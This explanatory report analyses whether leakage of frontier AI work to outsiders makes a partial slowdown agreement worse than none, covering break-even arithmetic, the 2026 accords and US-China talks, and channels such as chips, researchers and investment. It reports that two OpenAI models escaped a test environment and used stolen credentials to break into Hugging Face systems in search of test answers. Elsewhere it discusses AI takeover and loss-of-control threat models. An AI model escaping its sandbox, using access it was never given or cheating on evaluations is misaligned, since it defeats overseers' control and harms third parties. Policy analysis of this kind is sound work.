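# Whether leakage makes a partial frontier AI agreement worse than none

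## What a partial AI agreement is, and what leakage means

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and the work of building its successors. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, do that work. They need enormous amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. During 2026 a growing number of people in the industry argued that this work may soon have to slow down. They fear that people will misuse AI systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop, which is called loss of control.

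A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so most proposals involve an agreement. An agreement is partial if it limits or slows frontier AI but some capable states or developers, called outsiders here, have not joined. Those that have accepted its limits are its parties. Any agreement in the next few years will probably be partial, so it is important to know what outsiders would do.

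### A worked example

In a simple example, countries A and B do most of the world's frontier AI work and country C does a little. A crude measure of this work is the compute that each country's developers use to train frontier models in a year. With no agreement, A and B would together use 100 units next year and C would use 10. A and B sign an agreement that cuts their joint total to 50. C refuses to sign, and its developers use 20.

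Ten of C's units are a coverage gap, because C's developers would have spent them with or without the agreement. The other ten are leakage, the extra risky development that outsiders do because the agreement exists. Perhaps some engineers left A for C, or C's government saw a chance to catch up and bought more chips. The leakage rate is the outsiders' added development divided by the parties' reduction, so here it is 10/50, or 20%. The world total still falls from 110 units to 70.

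The agreement causes the leakage but not the coverage gap. If A and B ended it, C's extra ten units would go away and the 50 units that A and B had given up would come back, but C's original ten would remain. Blaming the agreement for all 20 of C's units therefore doubles the real figure. The coverage gap limits how much A and B can achieve, which is a reason to want C in the agreement, but not a reason to think A and B were better off without one.

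Leakage is measured against what C would have done this year without the agreement, which nobody can observe and so always has to be estimated. Suppose C spent 10 units last year and 20 this year, after A and B slowed down. C's effort doubled, but if its government had ordered the chips years earlier and C would have spent 20 units anyway, the leakage is zero.

Leakage can also be negative. If C's developers mostly build on methods that companies in A publish, a slowdown in A leaves them with less to build on, and they might train fewer models and spend seven units instead of ten. Leakage is different from cheating, in which a company in A breaches the agreement by secretly training a model above the limit. The remedy for cheating is verification, the technical and institutional means of checking that a party keeps its commitments.

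### The two positions

Critics of partial agreements think the work will move to less careful developers, because the developers most willing to accept limits are likely to be the more careful ones. Ten extra units in C could then add more risk than A and B removed by giving up 50. The parties also lose some of their lead, and with it some of their influence over how the technology develops. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports the worry that a firm slowing down by itself would fall behind less cautious rivals, as well as the national version, a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage.

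Defenders think a leaky agreement can still be well worth having. The leading developers largely set the pace for everyone, so when they slow down, the most dangerous capabilities arrive later, even if outsiders speed up somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models safer. Defenders also expect the parties to establish norms and work out how to check compliance, both of which a wider agreement would need later.

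### What exists in December 2026

No binding agreement between states limits frontier AI development. Instead, there is a request from employees, a plan from one chief executive, a voluntary accord among American companies, and a dialogue between the United States and China.

In "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement published on 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately advancing frontier capabilities more slowly than possible, without stopping. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. A week earlier, Nolan recounts, two OpenAI models had broken out of an internal test environment and reached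 the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, looking for the answers to a test they were taking.

The signatories wanted the option to slow down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, a point that Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who blogs as thezvi, stressed when he reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They said no company or country could be expected to create that option alone, because competitive pressure puts whoever slows first at a disadvantage. The worry behind the leakage argument is therefore part of the statement's case for acting together.

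Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI added that the need for pacing might arise "at some point in the future". A count that thezvi quotes found 546 signatures from Anthropic, close to a tenth of its staff, against 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%). Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was absent. The signatories also held different views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, thought the wording understated the risk.

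Amodei went further in September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

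- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

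The middle step is plainly a partial agreement, and it is where leakage to China becomes a relevant question. In November, Amodei tied the plan more firmly to keeping China behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips or chip-making equipment abroad. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also outlines possible legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI taking over the work of building better AI), and pacing. These are only proposals, and although Anthropic has taken what Amodei describes as first steps towards following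 them voluntarily, that binds nobody else.

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

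The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories accepted no limit on how fast they advance or how much compute they use. It is therefore not a partial agreement as defined above, and there is no cut in development for outsiders to undo. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to signatories to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

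Governments have agreed to even less. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and on the day Xi arrived for talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. It includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel between the two governments for communicating about AI incidents.

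US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the American side expected, among other things, that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states explicitly that there was no commitment to slow AI development. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

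Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers how armed forces use AI and would leave companies free to train models as large as they like. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and in the same week the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed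 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Three sizes of partial agreement

No agreement to limit frontier AI exists yet, so arguments about leakage are about proposals, and people often have quite different ones in mind. Proposals of three sizes come up repeatedly.

The smallest partial agreement would cover companies in one country, in practice the United States. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published a plan for international coordination but suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get developed within a jurisdiction, which can be one country or many. If American companies made such an agreement voluntarily, the outsiders would include any American companies that declined, and leakage could happen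 inside the United States as engineers and customers moved to them. A law would cover those companies too, so leakage would then mean extra development abroad, by foreign companies or by American ones that moved work out of the law's reach.

A group of democracies would close off many of those places. China would be by far the most important outsider, and leakage would mostly mean whatever Chinese developers did beyond their existing plans. Those plans are already large, so the coverage gap would also be large and easy to mistake for leakage. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues against Amodei that if the risks are as great as he believes, governance must extend beyond a single democratic coalition, and it calls for a United Nations process on verification. That is mainly an objection about coverage, because it would hold even if Chinese developers did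 not respond to the democracies' slowdown.

The largest of the three has only the United States and China as parties. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a signatory of "Pacing the Frontier", says he thinks a coordination mechanism could begin with just those two countries, and he expects their commitment to sway others. The coverage gap would be small at the start, because the two countries do most of the frontier work. Leakage would occur if developers, money or chips moved to third countries, or if third countries expanded their own programmes because the leaders had slowed. If third countries were instead swayed as Ball expects, any that slowed down without signing would produce negative leakage, and any that signed would become parties.

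The same Chinese training run can therefore count as three different things. Under an agreement among democracies, it is part of the coverage gap if the developer had planned it anyway, and leakage if the developer started it because the democracies slowed down. Under an agreement between the United States and China, a run above the limit is a breach. The claim that "the work will just go to China" applies to agreements that leave China out. Someone who objects to a US-China agreement because of leakage has to name another place the work would go.

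## When leakage raises total risk: the arithmetic

A leaky agreement can still lower total risk, depending on how much development moves outside it and how much more dangerous the same work is there.

Let A now stand for an amount rather than a country: the units of risky development that the parties give up. Outsiders respond by adding L times A units, where L is the leakage rate. Each unit carries a risk of r_in when a party does the work and r_out when an outsider does it. The agreement removes r_in × A of risk and adds r_out × L × A. Total risk rises only if the addition exceeds the removal, and since A appears in both it cancels:

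L > r_in / r_out

The ratio on the right is the break-even leakage rate. Suppose outsiders are three times as risky per unit, which puts break-even at 33%. Suppose also that the parties give up 30 units that carry one point of risk each. At 15% leakage, outsiders add 4.5 units carrying 13.5 points of risk, so total risk falls by 16.5 points. At 50% leakage, they add 15 units carrying 45 points, so total risk rises by 15 points.

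| Outsiders' risk per unit, compared with the parties' | Break-even leakage rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 67% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 5 times | 20% |
| 10 times | 10% |

In the earlier example, the parties gave up 50 units of work and the third country added ten, so leakage was 20%. Total risk rises only if the third country's work is more than five times as risky per unit as the parties' work.

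The coverage gap appears nowhere in the condition, because it adds the same risk with or without the agreement. (This stops being true in some of the cases below.)

### When the agreement also makes the parties safer

Most proposals would change how the parties do their remaining work as well as how much they do. The AI Futures Project, for instance, suggests that the US government could eventually require companies to use about a quarter of their compute for safety research and publish the results.

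Let D be the development the parties would have done without an agreement, so that they still do D − A. Let d be the amount by which the agreement lowers the risk of each remaining unit. The agreement now removes r_in × A through the cut and d × (D − A) through safer work, so:

Break-even leakage rate = [r_in × A + d × (D − A)] / (r_out × A)

If D = 100, A = 30, r_in = 1, r_out = 3 and d = 0.2, the cut removes 30 points of risk and safer work removes another 14, for a total of 44. Outsiders would add 90 points if they replaced the whole cut. The agreement therefore breaks even at a leakage rate of 44/90, or about 49%, compared with 33% if it did not make the remaining work safer.

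When the cut is smaller, a larger share of it can leak before total risk rises. If the parties gave up only ten units but achieved the same improvement per unit, break-even leakage would be 93%, because the improvement would cover 90 units and outsiders would have only ten to replace. An agreement with only safety standards would leave no cut for outsiders to replace, but expensive standards could still push work abroad. A formula that ties outsiders' response to the size of the cut would not include that shift.

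The safety term can also be negative. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute unused for capabilities work, which could fuel a very fast burst of progress once the agreement dissolved. If that danger made the parties' remaining work 0.2 points riskier per unit on balance, break-even would fall to 18%.

*Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) gives a climate economics version of the same formula, for industries in which only some firms face a carbon price. Ritz splits leakage into three parts: how dirty the unregulated firms are compared with the regulated ones, how much production moves to the unregulated firms, and how far the regulated firms clean up what they still make. These correspond to r_out / r_in, L and d. With the numbers above, Ritz's formula also gives 49%.

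Ritz's "carbon leakage" is the rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut under regulation, so its break-even is always 100%. The leakage rate here measures shifts in development, and corresponds to what Ritz calls output leakage. A carbon leakage rate of 60% therefore means that regulation still cut emissions, while an AI leakage rate of 60% could mean that the agreement greatly reduced total risk or greatly increased it, depending on how careful the outsiders are.

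Ritz assumes that the unregulated firms stay as dirty as they were, and the equivalent assumption for AI could easily be false. Outsiders might adopt safety methods that the parties publish, or they might see a chance to win and cut corners. Either change would affect all their work, including what they had planned anyway. Suppose outsiders would have done 20 units regardless, at three points of risk each. If the agreement raises their risk to 3.5 points per unit, break-even falls from 49% to 32%. If it lowers their risk to 2.5 points, break-even rises to 72%. So the coverage gap does matter if the agreement changes how safely outsiders do the work they would have done anyway.

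### What "risk per unit" leaves out

Counting risk per unit of development is crude. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing down a frontier company, separates two dangers. One comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

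A slowdown mostly postpones development. If the parties eventually make the same advances, they face the same danger from each one and spend more months with each model in use. A slowdown in which nobody learned anything could therefore increase risk even with no leakage. The benefit has to come from what people do with the extra time, such as finding ways to control stronger models before they build them. So it makes sense to count a unit of development as "given up" only if the parties never do it or do it later under much safer conditions.

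As Gan says, nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. In Gan's scenario, which takes its main targets from the AI Futures Project's judgments, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger of every later model by about 64%. If the true figure were close to zero, leakage would have little benefit to undo.

Large probabilities also can't simply be added. A 1% chance of catastrophe every month comes to about 11% over a year, rather than 12%, because a catastrophe can only happen once. Gan therefore adds up monthly hazards and converts the total to a probability at the end. The break-even condition still holds if r_in and r_out are hazards, since the probability rises whenever the total hazard does.

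### When it matters who gets there first

The sums so far add up everyone's development. They fail if the danger comes from whoever first crosses a threshold, for example by building the first AI that can take over AI research or escape human control. Even a lot of careless work well below the threshold may then do little harm, but a small change in who is likely to cross it first could matter enormously.

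In this illustrative example, the leader is eight months ahead of an outsider, and only the first crossing of the threshold affects the risk of catastrophe. If the leader crosses today, the risk is 10%, and each month of delay lowers it by half a percentage point because the leader spends the time on safety. If the outsider crosses first, the risk is 20%.

A six-month delay lowers the risk to 7% and leaves the leader two months ahead. A delay of just under eight months lowers it to close to 6%, the lowest it can go. With a 12-month delay, the outsider crosses first and the risk rises to 20%, twice the risk with no delay.

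This example involves no leakage. The outsider arrives in month eight whatever the leader does, and all the harm from the 12-month delay comes from development the outsider had already planned. When order matters, a coverage gap alone can therefore make an agreement worse than none, which could not happen when only totals counted. Leakage makes the problem worse by shortening the lead. If it brings the outsider's arrival forward by three months, the lead is five months and even the six-month delay ends at 20%.

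In practice nobody knows the lead exactly. Suppose the outsider has no chance of getting there first without the six-month delay, but some chance with it. The expected risk with the delay is 7% if that chance is zero, and rises by 0.13 points for each percentage point the chance increases. It reaches the original 10% when the chance is about 23%, so the delay does more harm than good if the chance is higher than that.

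Parties can also end a delay early. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. In the group's rough example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover falls from 75% at full speed to around 40% when the United States regulates alone but stays ahead.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a treaty could allow for this. Signatories might have legal grounds to leave if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than theirs, because that would be a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that signatories can stay ahead of a newcomer that has just acquired enough chips. In the example above, a leader that had stopped completely would need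 to restart by month eight, so it would have to give notice by month four. An exit clause only helps if signatories detect an outsider's progress early enough to use it.

How much it matters which country finishes first depends on what happens afterwards. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind, and calculates the probability of catastrophe under two assumptions. In one, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either finishes developing AI that surpasses human experts, perhaps because that country can use it defensively. In the other, the second country keeps going and remains dangerous until it also finishes.

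| Leader's policy, while the follower races | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe if both countries carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Cap on the leader's monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Using only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

These figures come from assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but the differences between them are informative. The pause lowers risk by 51 percentage points if the winner can end the danger, but by only five if it cannot. The last two policies lower the risk from the leader's own work but raise the risk for the world if the winner can end the danger. They slow the leader mostly in the late stages, when models are already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up while both countries are at their most dangerous.

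There is no leakage in Gan's model either. The follower does its own research on a fixed path and copies some of the leader's, so a slower leader gives it less to copy. On any given date, the follower is no further along than it would have been in a race. Someone who measured only the follower's extra development would conclude that the cap on risk was working.

Leakage can also be less harmful when the outsider is far behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms and assumes that the danger depends on the more advanced one. The trailing firm's extra work adds no immediate danger unless it takes the lead. On that view, an agreement could have a high leakage rate to a careless but distant outsider and lose little of its benefit. The simple break-even rate would then be too pessimistic about distant outsiders, though it could be too optimistic about a close rival.

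### Does one reckless project cancel everyone's caution?

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In a November 2025 post, the team wrote that a single "uncautious non-party AI project" that reached extinction-level capabilities would "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". The annotated draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the danger of a non-signatory building even one superintelligence on a par with a mass thermonuclear exchange.

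If that is right, an agreement that leaves out a capable developer may be insufficient, but it is not necessarily worse than none. Suppose that without an agreement the parties' own work has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an outside project independently has a 20% chance. The chance of escaping both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so the total risk is 44%. If an agreement lowers the parties' risk to 10% and doesn't change the outside project's risk, the total falls to 28%.

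A 28% chance of catastrophe is much better than 44%, though it is still terrible, and most of it comes from the outside project. The agreement would do net harm only if it raised the outside project's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to more than about 38%. Even if the outside project were certain to kill everyone on a fixed date, the agreement would not raise the total risk, although it would no longer reduce it.

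To show that the agreement does harm, a critic has to show that it made the outside project more likely, earlier or more dangerous. It could plausibly do so. The MIRI team notes that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who moved to a non-party country could make a disproportionate difference there. The project could also be more dangerous because the parties had given up the more advanced AI they might have used to defend against it. But the existence of a reckless project is not evidence that the agreement had either effect.

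If superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whoever builds it, then it is harder to show that a partial agreement does harm. The parties' projects would be just as deadly as an outsider's, so it wouldn't be safer for the parties to finish first, and the risk would depend only on when the first project succeeds. If the leader could finish today and has an eight-month lead, its halt moves that date to eight months from now. Leakage would have to speed up the outsider by more than eight months before the halt did any harm. The worry that the wrong developer will win makes sense only if the right developer would be substantially safer.

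The MIRI team describes how partial adoption could do more harm than good. If only careful developers held back, careless ones could take the lead, which would make an AI takeover, human extinction or a war more likely. It still concludes that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker", because a coalition that controlled advanced chips could prevent or disrupt outside projects. In terms of the formula, the team expects its agreement to include measures that keep leakage low or make it negative.

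Anthropic argues more directly that a partial pause could be worse than none in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk from its models. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without strong ones, Anthropic says, the world could end up less safe because the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the more careful ones could no longer do the safety research they do now. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates this version of the policy to 24 February 2026 and describes its main justification as a collective action problem.

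Anthropic makes the right kind of argument because it specifies what its pause would change. It argues that the company setting the pace would be less careful and that there would be less safety research for anyone to use. But this argument concerns a single company whose closest rivals keep going. If those rivals paused too, the nearest remaining outsider would usually be further behind and would take longer to catch up. So the argument might hold for Anthropic pausing alone but not for an agreement among all the leading American companies.

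### The quantities to estimate

The answer for any particular agreement depends on a handful of quantities:

- **The leakage rate.** How much development do outsiders add for each unit the parties give up?
- **Relative carefulness.** How much riskier is a unit of development outside the agreement than inside it? If only totals matter, doubling this ratio halves the leakage that an agreement can tolerate.
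- **The safety gain.** How much safer do the parties make their remaining work, and how much does each month of delay lower the risk when they cross a dangerous threshold?
- **The effect on outsiders' existing plans.** Do outsiders adopt the parties' safety methods, or take more risks because they now have a chance of winning?
- **The lead.** How long can the parties delay before an outsider overtakes them, and how much does leakage shorten that time? In the illustrative example, an error of three months turned a gain into a loss.
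- **Warning time.** How soon would the parties notice an outsider catching up, and how quickly could they resume?

The danger could also come from the total amount of development, from the most advanced developer, or from whoever crosses a threshold first. We can't work out which from the leakage rate, but the answer determines whether a small, careless outsider far behind the frontier is a serious problem.

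## How AI development could move to countries outside an agreement

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose published "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", an essay in an online debate about whether governments should halt the training of models stronger than GPT-4, then the best available. Belrose thought any realistic pause would leave out some capable countries, and expected AI work to move there. Developers in the pausing countries would secretly train models on hardware elsewhere. The researchers who cared least about safety would join labs abroad, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause would promote AI investment to get ahead while others paused.

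The blog Astral Codex Ten summarised the replies in *Pause For Thought*. David Manheim, another participant, argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. He also wanted to restrict chip exports to countries that neither cooperated with the new regulators nor set up their own. He conceded afterwards that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had thought. Supporters of a "surgical" pause wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than the lead allowed.

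Belrose also assumed that AI in the countries outside would keep improving at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace". A reduced pace would be negative leakage, even though all three of the predicted movements would speed outsiders up. Both can be true because outsiders can gain researchers and money while losing a leader to copy, and the net change in their pace depends on which effect is larger.

Two American decisions in 2026 provide much of the recent evidence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone until the government reversed the order. On 19 November a new rule began to require licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. Neither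 decision was an agreement to slow down, but each suddenly cut people off from something they had been using, which gives some idea of where customers, money and chips go after such a cutoff.

### Companies and training runs

A company can train its models abroad without relocating, and Chinese companies already do this on a large scale. American export controls stopped them from buying the best chips, but until November did not stop them from renting the same chips in other countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

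The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). About two-thirds of that rental demand is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32% of the working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The true share is uncertain because there is no public data, and could be as high as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

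So training can move quickly if there is capacity to rent. An American developer facing limits at home could also try to move its training abroad, unless the limits applied to the company wherever it trained. The November rule would not be enough to stop this, because although it requires licences to ship advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil, it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, and its limits on renting apply to Chinese companies, not American ones.

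The rule shows that governments can restrict remote training. Its threshold is low, equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot responded by looking harder for capacity in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. If Moonshot lost all its overseas access, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more. Developers can therefore move work abroad, but their ability to do so depends on the countries that control the chips.

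Whole companies are harder to move. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a 2023 list of open questions, includes whether an American lab could effectively relocate and whether American rules could reach it if it did. A law that applied to anyone selling AI in the United States would still cover a company that moved abroad, unless it gave up its American customers. A company that moved to China would also face the American chip controls.

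The evidence that companies would leave is mostly warnings from the companies themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that safety rules make countries lose the AI race, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will send development to places with little oversight. OpenAI also told a British consultation on copyright that companies make strategic decisions about where to train their models. OpenAI would have to follow the rules it was warning about, so its statements are weak evidence of what it would do.

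### Researchers

Many of the people who build frontier AI in the United States could work elsewhere. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the country had trained abroad. They also say that up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad.

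These figures show how many researchers might have somewhere else to go, but not how many would leave if their employers slowed down. That would depend largely on what the agreement restricted. Under a cap on the largest training runs, companies would still need researchers to improve existing models, make them cheaper and work on safety. A complete halt would leave many more people without the work they want to do, as would rules like the June order, which covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including many Anthropic employees.

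A researcher can take years of unpublished knowledge to an employer outside the agreement within months. Unlike chips, this knowledge is hard for a government to track. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and most employers outside the agreement have much less of it. Someone who leaves a company with hundreds of thousands of chips for one with a few thousand will probably get less done, at least until the new employer can buy more.

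Remote work, which Belrose raised, makes this channel harder to close. A government could forbid its residents to work on frontier training for outsiders, but it would have to find out who was doing so. Belrose also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to leave first. This is a plausible guess, since people who agreed with a slowdown would have less reason to leave, but it isn't evidence that many researchers would leave.

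### Investment

Stock markets reacted to the June order within days. On the Monday after Anthropic withdrew its models, shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, were up 34% in Hong Kong, according to 金融界's *智谱一度飙升48%！海外顶尖模型遭出口管制，AI国产替代逻辑再被引爆* (2026). But its rival MiniMax was up only 2%. If investors had expected customers to switch to Chinese AI in general, MiniMax should have gained more. Z.ai had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, which could explain much of the difference.

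A higher share price helps a developer only if it sells shares. Z.ai soon considered doing so. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) describes a possible multibillion-dollar sale after a 2,000% rally and Anthropic's withdrawal. The shares had already multiplied several times since their January debut, so the order was at most part of the reason investors were interested.

US companies plan to spend so much on AI that shifting a small share of it could greatly increase the budget of a developer outside the agreement. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Five percent of that $650 billion would be nearly twice Alibaba's average planned annual investment.

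The money probably would not move so easily. Most of the $650 billion comes from companies with their own businesses to run, and a limit on training would not lead them to hand it to Chinese competitors. They might spend it on serving customers, or return it to shareholders, who could invest it anywhere. Anyone outside the agreement who did raise more money would still have to find chips. Data centres also take time to build, at least four months by Finke's estimate, and usually much longer.

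Belrose also expected governments to put in money. China's government already spends heavily on AI and chips, and Chan thinks American export controls pushed it to develop a domestic chip industry faster. But those controls created a shortage, while an agreement among other countries to slow down would instead give China an opportunity, so its government might respond differently.

### Cheaper chips and electricity

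If the parties buy fewer chips, the price should fall and outsiders should be able to afford more. A similar shift happened in the opposite direction in November, when the new rule made it harder for data centres across Asia to rent computing power to Chinese companies. They began offering it to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The hourly rental price of a B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

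Those prices come from one start-up's index. They had started falling in October, before the rule took effect, and were still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the same period. The loss of Chinese customers probably contributed to the fall, but the figures do not show by how much.

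Outsiders benefit from lower prices only if they can buy at them. Rental prices in Asia were falling, but *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips in China had surged to $2.8 million as both of the country's routes to Nvidia computing power ran short. Export controls had partly separated China from the rest of the market. If American companies cut their purchases while the controls stayed in place, the cheaper chips would go mainly to buyers in countries other than China.

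The parties might not give up many chips, because the same chips can train new models or run existing ones for customers. If an agreement limited only training, companies could use their spare chips to serve more people, and demand for chips might hardly fall. An agreement to stop building data centres would have a much larger effect on chip prices.

Electricity is different because it does not travel far, so power that an American data centre no longer uses cannot run one in China. An agreement could make traded equipment such as transformers cheaper for outsiders, but this is deduced from how the market works, and no effect has been measured. Cheaper power would probably not help China much. Chan says China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that chips and money are the main constraints on its AI companies.

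### Customers

Customers can switch models faster than a company can move a data centre. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as a model that nobody could take away. Rio de Janeiro's city government soon published a model based on Alibaba's open Qwen models. A Japanese lab promoted a new model as having no export-control risk.

Most of the growth in the use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, happened without any American slowdown, so it should be attributed to the coverage gap rather than to the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser say these models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon 2026) reports that even in the week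 Anthropic withdrew its models, the four most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

More users also may not bring in more money for the next model. A company that downloads a free Chinese model and runs it on its own computers may pay the developer nothing. Chan says American companies earn much more directly from their models because most of them are closed and require payment. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, describes Chinese developers as competing for reach, with free models that are good enough for many uses. The link between users and funding could strengthen, though, since Anthropic's paper says Chinese labs seem to be keeping more of their best models proprietary.

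An agreement to slow down would also be less disruptive than the June order, because customers would keep the models they already had and the parties' models would stay ahead at first. Customers would switch to outsiders' models fastest after a sudden withdrawal. In a slowdown, they would have more reason to switch as outsiders caught up, so switching would matter more over two years than over six months.

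### When a slower frontier slows the followers

The size of any negative leakage depends on how much outsiders learn from the leaders. They read the leaders' published research, build on open-weight models, and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

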